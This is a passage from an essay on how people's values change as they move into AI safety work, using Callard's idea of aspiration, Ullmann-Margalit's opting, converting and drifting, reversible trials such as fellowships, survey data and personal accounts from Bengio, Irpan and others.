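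Side bets add to the difficulty. At the reading group, she knows little about safety research but can leave without losing anything. By the fifth position she knows the field well, but that knowledge is hardest to act on then, because her friends, reputation and home depend on her work.

Drifting can therefore be reasonable, even if it isn't optimal. It is reasonable when the person couldn't easily have seen where she was heading, took account of what she learned at each step, and could still turn back for most of the way. Drifting into drug addiction usually fails the last condition quite early, because the drug itself makes it harder to stop.

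### Aspiration

A slow change of values can be deliberate rather than drift. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2017) describes aspiration, in which people work toward values they only partly grasp. In her early twenties she entered a doctoral program in Classics at Berkeley. Asked what she hoped to get out of it, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She wouldn't have said that she had decided to become a classicist, because she knew how little she understood of what was good about it. But she was trying to come to like it, not just sampling it like a new flavor of ice cream. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She gradually began to see what the texts were worth, though her career as a classicist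 was short.

Callard contrasts this with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary, where almost every dish contained meat. She decided that a good guest wouldn't keep refusing the food, and even set out to enjoy it. She already valued hospitality, so she could see from the beginning what she would gain by changing.

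An aspirant can't see this, so she needs an unusual kind of reason, which Callard calls "proleptic". Part of a proleptic reason appeals to the person she is now, and part belongs to the person she is trying to become. Nadia might go to the reading group because she enjoys technical puzzles, but also because she admires how the other members seem to care about people they will never meet, a concern she doesn't yet share. She would know that the puzzles were only part of her reason for going.

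An aspiring Nadia could pass through the same five positions as a drifting one, with the same scores, but her reason for changing would be different. Callard, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that a change is a person's own work if she makes it because she sees a reason to be in the resulting condition. The drifter has a reason for each step, but none for becoming the person she is at the end. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) presents the general difficulty as a dilemma. If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out who I already was. If they don't, then "I change, but I do not change myself." Callard's solution is that the values a person is working toward can guide her steps before she fully has them. This doesn't help a drifter, because she isn't working toward any. Callard's book *Aspiration* uses "drift" for incremental changes whose size a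 person sees only in retrospect.

For an aspirant, then, the last row of the table has some authority over the earlier ones, because she was trying to get there. But it has this authority only if the values she was aiming at are good. Callard's 2017 essay assumes that the changes it discusses are for the better. Krista Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, reports Callard's argument that nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because there is no value in being one. Thomason finds this too strict, and wonders whether the band Motörhead could have aspired to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. Either way, an aspirant has no guarantee that her new values are good, because working hard to appreciate a worthless cause feels much like working hard to appreciate Greek.

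The line between aspiring and drifting is also blurred. Thomason imagines starting to exercise early in the morning because no other time is free. She then begins to wake early on other days, finds that it helps her work, and is surprised one day to realize that she has become a morning person. She noticed the benefits of mornings along the way but never set out to become one. This looks like minor drift, but Callard allows that people sometimes find they have been aspiring for a while without having decided to. Looking back, a person could describe many gradual changes as either aspiring or drifting, and most people would prefer to describe them as growth.

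Thomason suspects that academics, who tend to be deliberate about their own lives, overestimate how many changes are aspirational, and she is probably right. It would help to ask Nadia, while she is still at the second or third position, whether she is trying to learn to care about anything. If the question makes no sense to her, she isn't aspiring, even if her choices later look like aspiration.

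### Seeing neither a choice nor its size

A person may also have neither of the beliefs that define opting. The doctoral student whose supervisor moved the whole laboratory into AI safety is an example. Callard mentions a woman who loses her accent over years abroad, and a man who exercises a little less each day without noticing the change. Accents and exercise habits aren't part of a person's core, but values can change in the same way. After ten years abroad, the woman may also have lost her old views about family and money.

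The man who exercises less isn't converting, although that may seem the closest of the three modes because a convert doesn't believe that she has a choice. Converts typically feel compelled, but if someone asked this man whether he could go for a run, he would say of course. It hasn't occurred to him that there is anything to decide. A "no" in the first column of the awareness table can therefore mean either that a person thinks there is no other way or that she hasn't thought about it. Ullmann-Margalit's description of converting fits only people who think there is no other way.

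We could instead widen drifting to include such people, as everyday English does. This would be convenient, but it would obscure a difference between Nadia and the student. Nadia's five positions raise a problem because she made a decision at each one and had a reason for it, so we can ask whether her reasons were good and whether together they justify the overall change. The student made no such decisions, so we can ask only whether he should have noticed what was happening, which is a question about his attention more than his reasoning.

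Ullmann-Margalit's three modes therefore can't classify everyone whose values change. She meant them only as ways of going through a big decision, and from the student's point of view there wasn't one. This matters for careers because people's values may also shift while they stay in the same job and the organization changes around them. A friend may soon ask the student whether he actually wants to work on AI safety. He will then see that he could change laboratories, and staying will become a decision, which he will make with whatever values he has picked up in the meantime.

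## Dividing a big decision into reversible steps

Nadia could also enter AI safety gradually on purpose. She could take three months' leave from the bank to work on a safety project, then decide whether to ask for longer. Ullmann-Margalit suggested something like this for people who face a decision big enough to count as opting. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man could live with him first, to get a foretaste of life as his wife and of who she would be. An academic offered a chair in a country she has never visited could negotiate to teach there for a term, then perhaps spend a year there with her family, before deciding whether to accept.

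This small-step strategy removes two defining features of opting, which Ullmann-Margalit thought were also its heaviest psychological burdens. No step is a dramatic break in the person's life or a point of no return. By the time the academic decides about the chair, she probably won't see the decision as opting any more.

She knew from the beginning that the steps might end in emigration, and after each one she could stop and consider whether to go on. A drifter may make the same moves without knowing where they could lead or planning any stopping points, so to an onlooker she might seem to have drifted abroad.

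If the last decision no longer looks big, the academic may have learned enough to foresee her life in the new country, which would be a good sign. The worse possibility is that the year there has already changed her, in which case she made the big decision when she moved her family, thinking it was a trial.

### What a trial is worth

In *Second Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list taking small steps among several strategies for making decisions easier, along with following a rule, delegating and picking. They call choosing such a strategy a second-order decision, because the person chooses how to decide before making the decision itself. Marilyn, for example, takes a small step by going to night school to see whether she is really interested in law. Small steps need little thought in advance or at each stage. They suit someone whose decision is unlike any she will make again,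 so working out a rule for it would be pointless.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit cite computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve a simulated region's problems through measures such as drilling wells and vaccinating children. Most participants caused disasters because they missed the side effects. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps. But drilling a well doesn't change what the planner wants, so these experiments support small steps only as a way of coping with ignorance.

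A trial can be worth taking even when moving directly would be a mistake. Take the earlier case in which Nadia should stay in software, at 60, because she was equally likely to end up valuing research at 80 or at 10. Now suppose that three months' leave would tell her which it is, at a cost of 5 in lost pay and trouble, and for simplicity count only the values she would end up with. She would move if the answer was 80 and return to the bank if it was 10:

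0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 65

The trial beats staying, but only because she can go back. If she had to resign, and the best software job she could find afterward was worth 40, the trial would be worth less than staying:

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 55

The result is the same if the bank keeps Nadia's job open but the three-month trial leaves her valuing it at only 40. The trial is reversible only if she can return to the job and still values it as much as she did before.

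### When small steps don't work

Ullmann-Margalit accepted that some decisions can't be divided into reversible steps. Edward VIII could not abdicate on a trial basis, for example, and nobody can have a child that way.

Other decisions can be divided, but the person may lose control of the steps. In *Shahar Hechtlinger*, an Unraveling Behavior podcast interview, Hechtlinger describes a version of the strategy called "testing the waters". The person looks for the setting where the consequences are least irreversible. If the response is good, she continues. If it is bad, she tries a different setting, or stops if she can't find one. Someone thinking of coming out might drop hints, then tell a few trusted friends. Hechtlinger's harder case is Christine Blasey Ford, who accused a nominee to the US Supreme Court of sexual assault. Ford began by anonymously contacting a journalist through a tip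 line, and then wrote to a senator. With each step, she revealed a little more that she could not take back, and her identity later came out without her consent.

A trial may also differ from the life it is meant to test. Hechtlinger mentions that babysitting doesn't show people what having their own child is like. Living together leaves out the promise to stay, which may be what worries the woman about marriage. A visiting teacher may escape the committees that take up much of a professor's week. Suppose Nadia's three months would mislead her three times in ten. If they went well, research would be worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, which is still less than 60. She should go back to the bank even after a good result, so there would be no point in taking the leave.

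The most serious problem with using a trial to make a big decision is that the trial may change the person who has to judge it. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit compare small steps to delegation, because the person leaves the decision to her future self, who may know more or be under less pressure. They note that anyone who delegates must worry whether the delegate will decide well. Ordinarily, a person can trust her future self to want roughly what she wants now. But if Nadia spends three months among safety researchers and comes back caring less about money, she has delegated the decision to someone who is already partly New Person.

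Her verdict would still be useful, since she would know far more about the work than she does now. She could make it easier to interpret by writing down beforehand what would count as a bad result, such as dreading Mondays or finding that nobody used her work. If she later dismissed those signs as unimportant, she would at least know that her standards had changed.

### Other ways of escaping the decision

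In her 1984/85 essay, Ullmann-Margalit described three ways people avoid opting. They divide the decision into reversible steps, pretend it is an ordinary decision, as the self-deceiving drifter does, or concentrate on one option until it seems inevitable. She speculated that people avoid opting because they may be badly equipped for such decisions, which are rare and demand everything of a person.

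All three let a person avoid making a big decision, but only small steps give her new information. If Nadia tells herself that the contract is just another job, or that she has no choice, she has no reason to find out more. Ullmann-Margalit offered no evidence for the speculation, and evidence would be hard to collect, because someone who had avoided a big decision by telling herself either of these things would sincerely report an ordinary decision or no decision at all.

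She imagined people in this position wishing they were either more rational or more instinctive. By 2006 instinct seemed to have some scientific support. A note in *Big Decisions* cites four studies of consumer choice by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues, who advised people facing a difficult decision to stop thinking about it and go with what feels right. In one study, according to Scientific American's *I Think, Therefore I Err?*, they surveyed shoppers leaving IKEA and a Dutch department store. Those who had deliberated less were happier with complex purchases such as furniture, but less happy with simple ones such as clothes.

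The laboratory version of this finding has not held up. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) asked 399 psychology students to choose among four cars and among four apartments. Each option had twelve features, and the best option had nine good ones. Each student made one choice after thinking and the other after three minutes of word puzzles. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. These results were about eight times as likely if distraction had no advantage as if it had the kind of advantage earlier experiments had reported. The researchers also combined 61 results, including their own, and found that the reports of an advantage came from small studies.

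This doesn't show that long deliberation is better. Students who could think for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, and did about as well as those who had to wait three minutes. Choosing a fictional car is also a middle-sized decision at most, because it doesn't change anybody's values. Even if the original finding had held up, Nadia could have learned little from it about whether to leave the bank.

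### Simple strategies for life-changing decisions

Hechtlinger's research is more relevant because she studies decisions that people have actually faced. In *The transformative potential of decisions*, an early version of this work, Hechtlinger, Leuker and Hertwig proposed that decisions differ in how transformative they can be, depending partly on how long people expect the effects to last. The later framework pairs each of five dimensions with a simple strategy, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

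| Dimension | Simple strategy | What Nadia might do |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflicting values** | Count the reasons on each side without weighing them | List five reasons to go and three to stay, and go |
| **Change of self** | Choose what fits one's ideal self | Ask which job suits the person she wants to become |
| **Unknown experience** | Learn from people who have made the choice | Talk to engineers who moved and engineers who went back |
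| **Irreversibility** | Test the waters | Take three months' leave |
| **Risk** | Advance in small steps while limiting possible harm | Save six months' rent before resigning |

The strategies can conflict. Nadia's list may favor going while the engineers who went back advise against it, and the framework has no rule for choosing between strategies. The ideal self also raises the earlier question of whose ideals count.

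*How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) reports five studies from the UK, the US, Germany, India and Nigeria. People in all five countries relied mainly on simple strategies, and those who did were as satisfied with the outcomes as people who used more complex ones. Only people in the Western countries tended to recommend more complex strategies to others, which suggests that the ideal of weighing everything is partly cultural.

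Satisfaction is a weak test of a big decision, because New Person is the one reporting it. Hechtlinger speculates in Unraveling Behavior that people who can't reverse a decision find ways to convince themselves it was for the best. People in the studies also chose their own strategies, and may have saved the complex ones for harder decisions. Still, the studies give Nadia little reason to think a more elaborate calculation would make her happier.

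### Fellowships, grants and leaves of absence

Several existing programs offer small steps for people who are curious about AI safety work. In *Survey results*, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders in the field how newcomers should build their skills. They most often named, in order, courses from the training organization BlueDot, the Talos Fellowship, MATS, and fellowships from the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA and Pivotal. A course is the smallest of these steps, since Nadia could take one in the evenings.

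MATS, a research fellowship, is a much bigger step. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows work with a mentor for twelve weeks and receive a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and travel. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced the autumn program as part of a move to three a year. It ran for ten weeks and ended on December 4. A fellowship or a short grant for independent research would fund Nadia's trial, but whether she could return to her old job would depend on her employer. A leave of absence would usually keep her job open without paying her. Doing a fellowship while on leave would protect her best.

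These trials can teach people a lot about themselves. One researcher spent about a year and a half trying different kinds of work, and learned from two fellowships that they burned out easily and needed a sustainable pace. A fellowship and its extension led to running an independent research group, and then to jobs at two organizations. But this researcher had started as a doctoral student in AI safety and already wanted to do technical research, so the trials helped them choose a role within the field and hardly tested whether they should be in it.

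The same is true of Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant who decided at 57, after talking with his son, to move into work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, Chapman recounts that by the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, 21 job applications and conversations with some 140 people. In June 2025 he became operations director of MATS. He took these small steps to carry out a decision he had already made, whereas someone using Ullmann-Margalit's strategy would still be deciding.

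### Whether fellows can still decline

Most MATS fellows stay in the field. About 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows over four years, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. In an earlier survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 78% of the 72 alumni who replied said they were doing alignment or control research, but only 46% of alumni replied. The true share could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, who were heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*

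Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether fellows had a real chance to decline. 80% might stay, however easy it was to leave, because nearly all of them arrived determined to work in AI safety, or because many arrived unsure but had resigned from their jobs to come and had nothing to go back to. Telling these apart would require asking fellows at the start how sure they were, and finding out what happened to the unsure ones who left. Leaving safety research is also different from returning to one's old life. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* mentions two alumni whose work at Anthropic included pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

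The stated purpose of MATS is to relieve a shortage of talent in alignment and security research, so its staff have reason to count a fellow who stays as a success. Medical schools have the same incentive, and that doesn't mean anyone pressures fellows. But MATS wasn't set up as a neutral trial, and Nadia shouldn't expect it to help her make the case for banking.

Some of the advice to newcomers also makes it harder to turn back. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours strongly recommended that people publish their work and write about their journey, because employers need to see what they can do. This helps people get hired, but if Nadia announces online that she is leaving finance to work on AI risk, she has made a side bet, and returning quietly to the bank will be more embarrassing. Several leaders also said that, except in technical research, a single course or fellowship can give people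 with talent or a few years of relevant experience enough background to be hired. These people might get a job offer before they have had time to decide whether they want one.

Nadia can keep her chance to decline by arranging what happens if she does nothing. *Second Order Decisions* distinguishes a rule, which settles a case in advance, from a presumption, which holds unless there is good reason to set it aside. A rule that she must return to the bank would make the trial pointless. A leave with a fixed end date instead creates a presumption that she goes back, so she needs a reason to stay in research. If she resigns and takes a contract that renews automatically, she needs a reason to leave, and by then most of the people she could discuss it with are her new colleagues.

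## How people enter AI safety work

Entering AI safety can involve coming to believe that AI is a grave danger, taking a job that aims to reduce that danger, and joining a community of people who share the concern. Nadia could make any one of these changes without the other two. She could become convinced of the danger and stay at the bank, or join the nonprofit because she likes the work, even though she thinks the danger is small. She could also spend most weekends with safety researchers without ever being convinced by their arguments.

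The changes may also happen in different ways, in which case no single label describes how a person entered AI safety work. Suppose Nadia drifts into the community over two years, converts to the belief one evening after reading a test report, and then compares two job offers by salary and commute.

The modes don't fit all three changes equally well. Taking a job is a decision, so Nadia could opt for it, feel that she had no alternative, or treat it as an ordinary choice. But she can't choose her beliefs that way. She can at most decide to read the arguments, or to spend time with people who accept them. How close a change of belief comes to conversion depends on how far it spreads. If she raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5% and otherwise sees the world as before, she has made an ordinary revision. If the new belief changes what she treats as evidence and what she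 cares about, and she can't imagine going back, she is close to converting. People usually join a community through many small decisions, such as going to a talk and then to a dinner, so they are more likely to drift into one than into a job.

### What an account would have to contain

To tell whether someone entered AI safety work by opting, converting or drifting, we would need to know what alternatives she thought she had, how big she expected the change to be, and what happened to her values afterward.

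| Mode | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Opting** | She seriously considered another option and expected the choice to change her values for good | She expected to be able to go back as much the same person |
| **Converting** | She knew that her life was changing and couldn't see herself doing anything else | She compared real alternatives before she decided |
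| **Drifting** | She took several steps for small reasons and noticed only later how much she had changed | She had the destination in mind from the start |
| **Ordinary decision** | She judged the options by what she already valued, and still values roughly the same things | She now ranks her options by values she didn't have before |

Few accounts cover all of this. Someone who writes before starting a job gives good evidence about the alternatives she saw, but can't yet know whether the job will change her. Years later she can describe a change, but converts' memories of how they changed are unreliable. Some phrases are also ambiguous. A person who calls her move obvious may have seen no alternative, or may have compared several and found one much better. When someone mentions no change in her values, it is reasonable to treat her decision as ordinary until other evidence turns up, because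 most job changes probably leave people much as they were.

### What surveys and interviews have found

In the early 2020s, when far fewer people worked on AI safety, an interviewer asked eleven researchers how they had entered the field. All of them knew at least a little about effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one or the other. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good. Members of the rationalist community try to improve their reasoning and often write on the forum LessWrong. Three of the researchers said that Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence" (2014), a book about the dangers of machines more capable than people, had strongly influenced their decision, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours.

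The interviewer warned of survivorship bias, since the eleven interviewees were not a random sample and excluded people who had tried the field and given up. Their short histories mention some alternatives. One researcher chose AI over quantitative trading after someone suggested it in his first year of college, and another moved from biology to machine learning after reading Bostrom. But the histories leave out whether trading or biology still looked like a real option when the two researchers decided.

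In 2020, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran a larger survey of people who were doing or considering work on risks to the long-term future, including risks from AI. According to Eli Rose's write-up, the invitations went mostly to people whom the staff or their advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Respondents named up to four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. Of the 867 answers, between 45% and 50% clearly concerned effective altruism or related ideas and communities. Others included a supportive family and an open-minded temperament. People whom Open Philanthropy knew were probably more likely than other entrants to have come in through the effective altruism community. Respondents were also describing what increased the good they expected to do, which is different from why they entered the field.

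*Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights* brings together several surveys, including one from 2022 in which machine learning researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were more worried about it. Thinking about the subject may have made them worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. A little informal evidence supports the second explanation. When a data scientist in Finland asked her friends what they had read before they became convinced of the danger, they most often replied that they had always thought the problem was important and had started reading for that reason.

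The same analysis includes a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organization that helped newcomers. Among people interested in the field, 89 from industry and 31 from universities answered a question about what would help them. Those in industry more often wanted jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics more often wanted reading lists and project ideas. In a separate survey of 61 people taking an introductory course, the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two planned to seek funding. All these people were already interested in the field, so their answers show more about the obstacles they faced than about why they became interested.

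MATS staff came closer to asking about alternatives when, at the start of one program, they asked scholars what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist (*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). Independent alignment research without a mentor made up 24% of the answers, a job at a technology company outside alignment 21%, and taking classes 13%. A scholar who would otherwise have written ordinary software that winter had an alternative in one sense, but she may not have been able to see herself choosing it. MATS staff also found that 35% of the earlier alumni they surveyed would have attended without a stipend. They may have been committed enough to come on any terms, but when staff followed up with alumni who had named low stipend figures, some mentioned savings or a job they could return to, which suggests they could afford to come because they had alternatives.

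The 2025 alumni survey covered a later stage. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that 32 respondents credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés and 24 with giving them professional connections. These are reasons people who wanted to work on AI safety were able to do so. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers only belief, reporting how convincing AI experts find different accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

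More recently, two interviewers talked to 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to enter the field, and to seven organization leaders and hiring specialists. The 18 came from technology, law, government, healthcare and other fields, and had worked for an average of 15 years. They mentioned concern about catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience, and a sense of responsibility that had grown with parenthood or age. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most of these interviewees had heard about the project through the interviewers' previous article on hiring in the field, so people with complaints about hiring may be overrepresented.

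Some interviewees also thought that recent job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had led experienced people to look for work with a purpose. Someone whose employer has just closed her department may feel, like a convert, that she has few alternatives, but for a different reason, since she would take her old job back if she could.

None of these surveys or interviews measured whether people believed, at the time, that they had a viable alternative. The distinction between the three modes depends on that belief, so nobody knows what share of entrants opted, converted or drifted. A fellowship could easily find out more by asking people, when they accept a place, what else they can seriously see themselves doing and how differently they expect to see the world in five years. It could then ask them about their values again five years later.

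### Understanding the danger and taking it seriously

Some individual accounts are more detailed than the surveys. In two of them, the writer understood the argument about AI years before taking it seriously.

A woman who had long been active in effective altruism read about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011. She could already see how a badly designed AI might end everything, but she didn't like the idea of spending money on the problem. She later identified three probable reasons. She was devoted to global health and didn't want another cause competing with it. The only way to help with AI risk seemed to be donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety nonprofit whose work she didn't understand. And the people worried about AI all seemed to be men from the Californian technology industry, whose culture she didn't share.

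In 2017 a friend and coworker of hers, a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, became alarmed about how soon powerful AI might arrive. The friend seemed to her like one of her own people. The idea suddenly made sense to her, and she began to feel that AI could be very bad for everything she cared about.

This looks like the world-savers whom Lofland and Stark observed, who came to accept the opinions of their friends. But it may have been sensible to take this friend more seriously than the Californians. Suppose she thought that a technology enthusiast had an 80% chance of worrying about AI if the danger was real and a 60% chance if it wasn't, while for a civil rights lawyer the chances were 40% and 10%. If she started with odds of 1 to 4 that the danger was real, each person's worry would change them as follows:

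Enthusiast: 1/4 × (0.8 / 0.6) = 1/3, a probability of 25%

Lawyer: 1/4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1, a probability of 50%

The lawyer's worry is stronger evidence because she was less likely to worry without a good reason. But she had once worked at an early version of the same institute, and became alarmed after talking to old friends from that time. She was therefore less independent of the Californians than her background suggested, and 50% would be too high.

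The change was sudden, as converting can be, but it lacked both of Ullmann-Margalit's marks of converting. She didn't come to think that her work on global health had been wrong, and she kept donating to global health. She also saw several possible responses to her new belief. She was already doing work that supported many causes, and decided that she couldn't be more useful by working on AI directly, though she began encouraging other people to consider careers in reducing catastrophic risks. She later criticized her earlier resistance, which she thought came more from group identity than from logic. This was probably an ordinary change of mind that loyalty to a group had delayed for six years.

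The change was deeper for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping AI under control. He understood Russell's arguments but hadn't fully digested what they meant for him and his career, and he still felt good about his research. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. He came to think with 90% confidence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. His concern grew gradually during the winter and spring of 2023.

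Bengio began by revising a forecast in light of new evidence, as scientists ordinarily do, but the revision changed how he saw his life's work. He had built his identity around bringing something good to humanity, and now wondered whether his research was doing the opposite. He called his earlier neglect of the dangers "wrong and short-sighted", a mild form of the condemnation that Ullmann-Margalit expected from converts. He also wrote that he could not "rationally reject the catastrophic possibilities", though on some days he wished he could brush these thoughts away. This resembles a convert's sense of having no alternative, but it concerned what he believed and left open what he should do.

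Bengio's account is the clearest case of converting among these, but it differs from Ullmann-Margalit's description in two ways. She thought causes and motives typically prevail over reasons in a conversion, whereas Bengio changed his mind largely because of evidence. He also judged his past work by a value he had held all along, that science should benefit people, so his basic values may not have changed much even though his outlook changed a great deal.

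Bengio later told the story differently. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he describes a "pivot" and says that love of his children "forced me into this". The 2023 essay also mentions his love for his grandchild, but as one part of a process that took months. The difference doesn't show that he had forgotten the arguments, because a speaker introducing a technical talk has to be brief. But someone who knew only the talk would think that emotion played a larger part and that the change was more sudden. The essay is better evidence because he wrote it within months of the events.

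Bengio's views have since changed again. Fortune (2026) reported in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because he thought his latest research pointed to a technical solution. Converts who explain everything by a single scheme don't usually revise their views like this. But the research that made him more optimistic was his own, so he had an interest in believing it.

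A third person, a data scientist in Finland, spent years considering the arguments about AI risk and was never convinced. She had studied machine learning as part of her master's degree, and joined a local effective altruism group in 2018. At first she avoided the question. She told people that the misuse of AI mattered more, then that she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on it. At one point engineered diseases seemed to her a more realistic threat to humanity than AI, and she was alarmed to realize that she seemed to believe in such risks only when she knew nothing about the subject.

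In 2021 she decided to find out. She finished Bostrom's book and took the danger less seriously than before. She liked Russell's better, and thought afterwards that people could approach the problem in a meaningful way, though it still seemed remote from any method she knew. She then took a course with other newcomers. During the discussions, she realized she was pretending to find the subject easier to accept than she did, and after each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. By 2022 she still had no settled view.

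She had many friends who believed in the danger, and spent much of her free time organizing the group. So she had the close bonds and intensive contact that Snow and Phillips found among converts, but they didn't convince her. She thought she would be happier if she could press a button and be convinced, but she refused to believe something just because it was convenient. She was also afraid of both answers. If the danger was real, most of her teachers and colleagues were wrong. If it wasn't, a movement she loved had made a huge mistake, and she might have to leave. She was writing before ChatGPT, so someone with her doubts today would have much more evidence to consider.

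People can also enter the field before they have settled what they think. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda recalls hearing as a newcomer that he should form his own beliefs rather than rely on those of smarter people. The pressure made him so anxious that he almost gave up on entering the field. By the time he wrote that he had reached a point he was comfortable with, he was already a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. His case suggests that a person's job doesn't show how firmly they believe in the danger.

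### Taking a job

Alex Irpan moved to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind in 2024, after eight years on a robotics team. He had been there longer than his last three managers and wanted a change. He had thought about moving three years earlier, but then he and his friends won a puzzle contest whose winners have to write the next one, and writing it took up all of 2022.

Irpan took seriously the argument that he should stay in robotics, because research rewards specialists and he would be giving up an advantage he had spent years building. But he had always cared more about how agents learn to act than about robots, and he expected software-only agents to work before general-purpose robots did. Safety research hadn't appealed to him in the early 2010s because it was so theoretical. By 2024 the field had moved closer to his interests, with plenty of practical work that suited his skills.

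He also thinks the danger is real. He once went through a list of questions about how likely AI was to become transformative, to develop goals, to seek power and to succeed, and arrived at a chance of about 2% that AI would wreck everything. He doesn't give the separate figures, but someone could reach that total like this:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02

Anyone who reasons this way can revise one figure without changing the others, or her values. Irpan thinks that a 2% risk of doom deserves attention, but he didn't present the move as a duty. He wrote that he wasn't calculating his expected utility, and that creating agents that choose good actions was "just a problem I'm really interested in". He added that the move might not be permanent. This suggests an ordinary decision, although he wrote about it only about a month after switching teams, and later work could still have changed him.

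A philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 came closer to opting. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the dangers of advanced AI, and left to help design Claude's character. Just after his last day there, he published a long account of his reasons. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic were building would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He had held views like these for years, so taking the job involved no change of belief.

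He considered several objections to joining Anthropic. One was that it might do more harm than good by speeding up the race to build powerful AI. He thought it probably did more good, but this question didn't settle the matter for him, because a person could do good work inside a harmful organization. Some critics think safety advocates should try to restrain AI companies from outside. He agreed that restraint was important, but thought the world also needed to learn how to make AI safe, and that people inside companies could help with both. He found it hardest to answer the worry that Anthropic was already taking too much of the field's talent, and accepted that he would add to the problem.

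He also expected the job might change him. People absorb the views of those around them, and he would own shares that could lose value if the company put safety first. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, and to arrange his finances so he could afford to leave. Before accepting, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his own work there. If he found he couldn't write as freely as he wanted, he would count that as a strong reason to leave.

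But he wouldn't promise never to move closer to his new colleagues' views, because he had no strong reason yet to distrust what he might later conclude.

He had the first belief that opting requires, since he wasn't sure that going was right and thought he might do more good elsewhere, though he kept the details of that comparison private. He only partly had the second, because he saw that his views might change but didn't expect to become a different person, and he kept a way out. The account was written before his first day, so readers can't tell from it whether the decision was big.

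A former cybersecurity worker described something more like a convert's sense of having no alternative, but it came after the decision. They had planned to work on AI since 2015 and studied computer science to do so, but put off the move to earn money first. In the fall of 2022 they quit their job and took a grant to spend a year learning to do safety research. Two months later, ChatGPT came out. Many newcomers entered the field, and by the end of 2023 employers were telling the worker that they received 400 to 700 applications for a single job, which would give an average applicant at most a 0.25% chance.

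By then the worker had found some temporary work and reached the final interviews at large AI companies, but had no permanent job. They were torn between moving on and feeling that they had to work on AI safety no matter what, and found it hard to return to anything else because nothing else could be as important. They also feared that if AI kept improving, the old jobs in software and security wouldn't come back. So both their values and the labor market led them to think they had no alternative, but only the first reason is a sign of converting.

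The worker quit in 2022 after a long period of planning, acting on values they had held for at least seven years, so this wasn't drifting. It looks like an ordinary decision, or like opting if they expected it to change them, which they don't mention. Ullmann-Margalit describes the shadow of an option the person rejected, but this worker was haunted by the thought of having made the same choice a year earlier, or ten.

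Of the four descriptions, an ordinary decision best fits how people take jobs. Irpan is the clearest case, and the other two based their decisions on beliefs and values they had held for years. Drifting into a job has probably also become harder. One of the eleven researchers quit a startup in 2018, went to a summer fellowship, and had a grant for safety research by the fall. One of the experienced professionals in the later interviews went through eight stages of selection in eight months for a role managing a small team. A person could still go through all that without realizing how much the job would change her, but she would almost certainly notice that she was trying to change careers.

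### Joining a community

The data scientist's entry into effective altruism looks much more like drifting. She started going to meetings to see her friends from university, and thought she might learn something useful. She began donating to charities the movement recommended, then helped to organize the group, and by 2021 she felt responsible for how she presented its ideas to others. None of these steps required a big decision. By the time she was examining her doubts about AI, she had a lot to lose by leaving, because she had staked her friendships on staying, which Becker calls making side bets.

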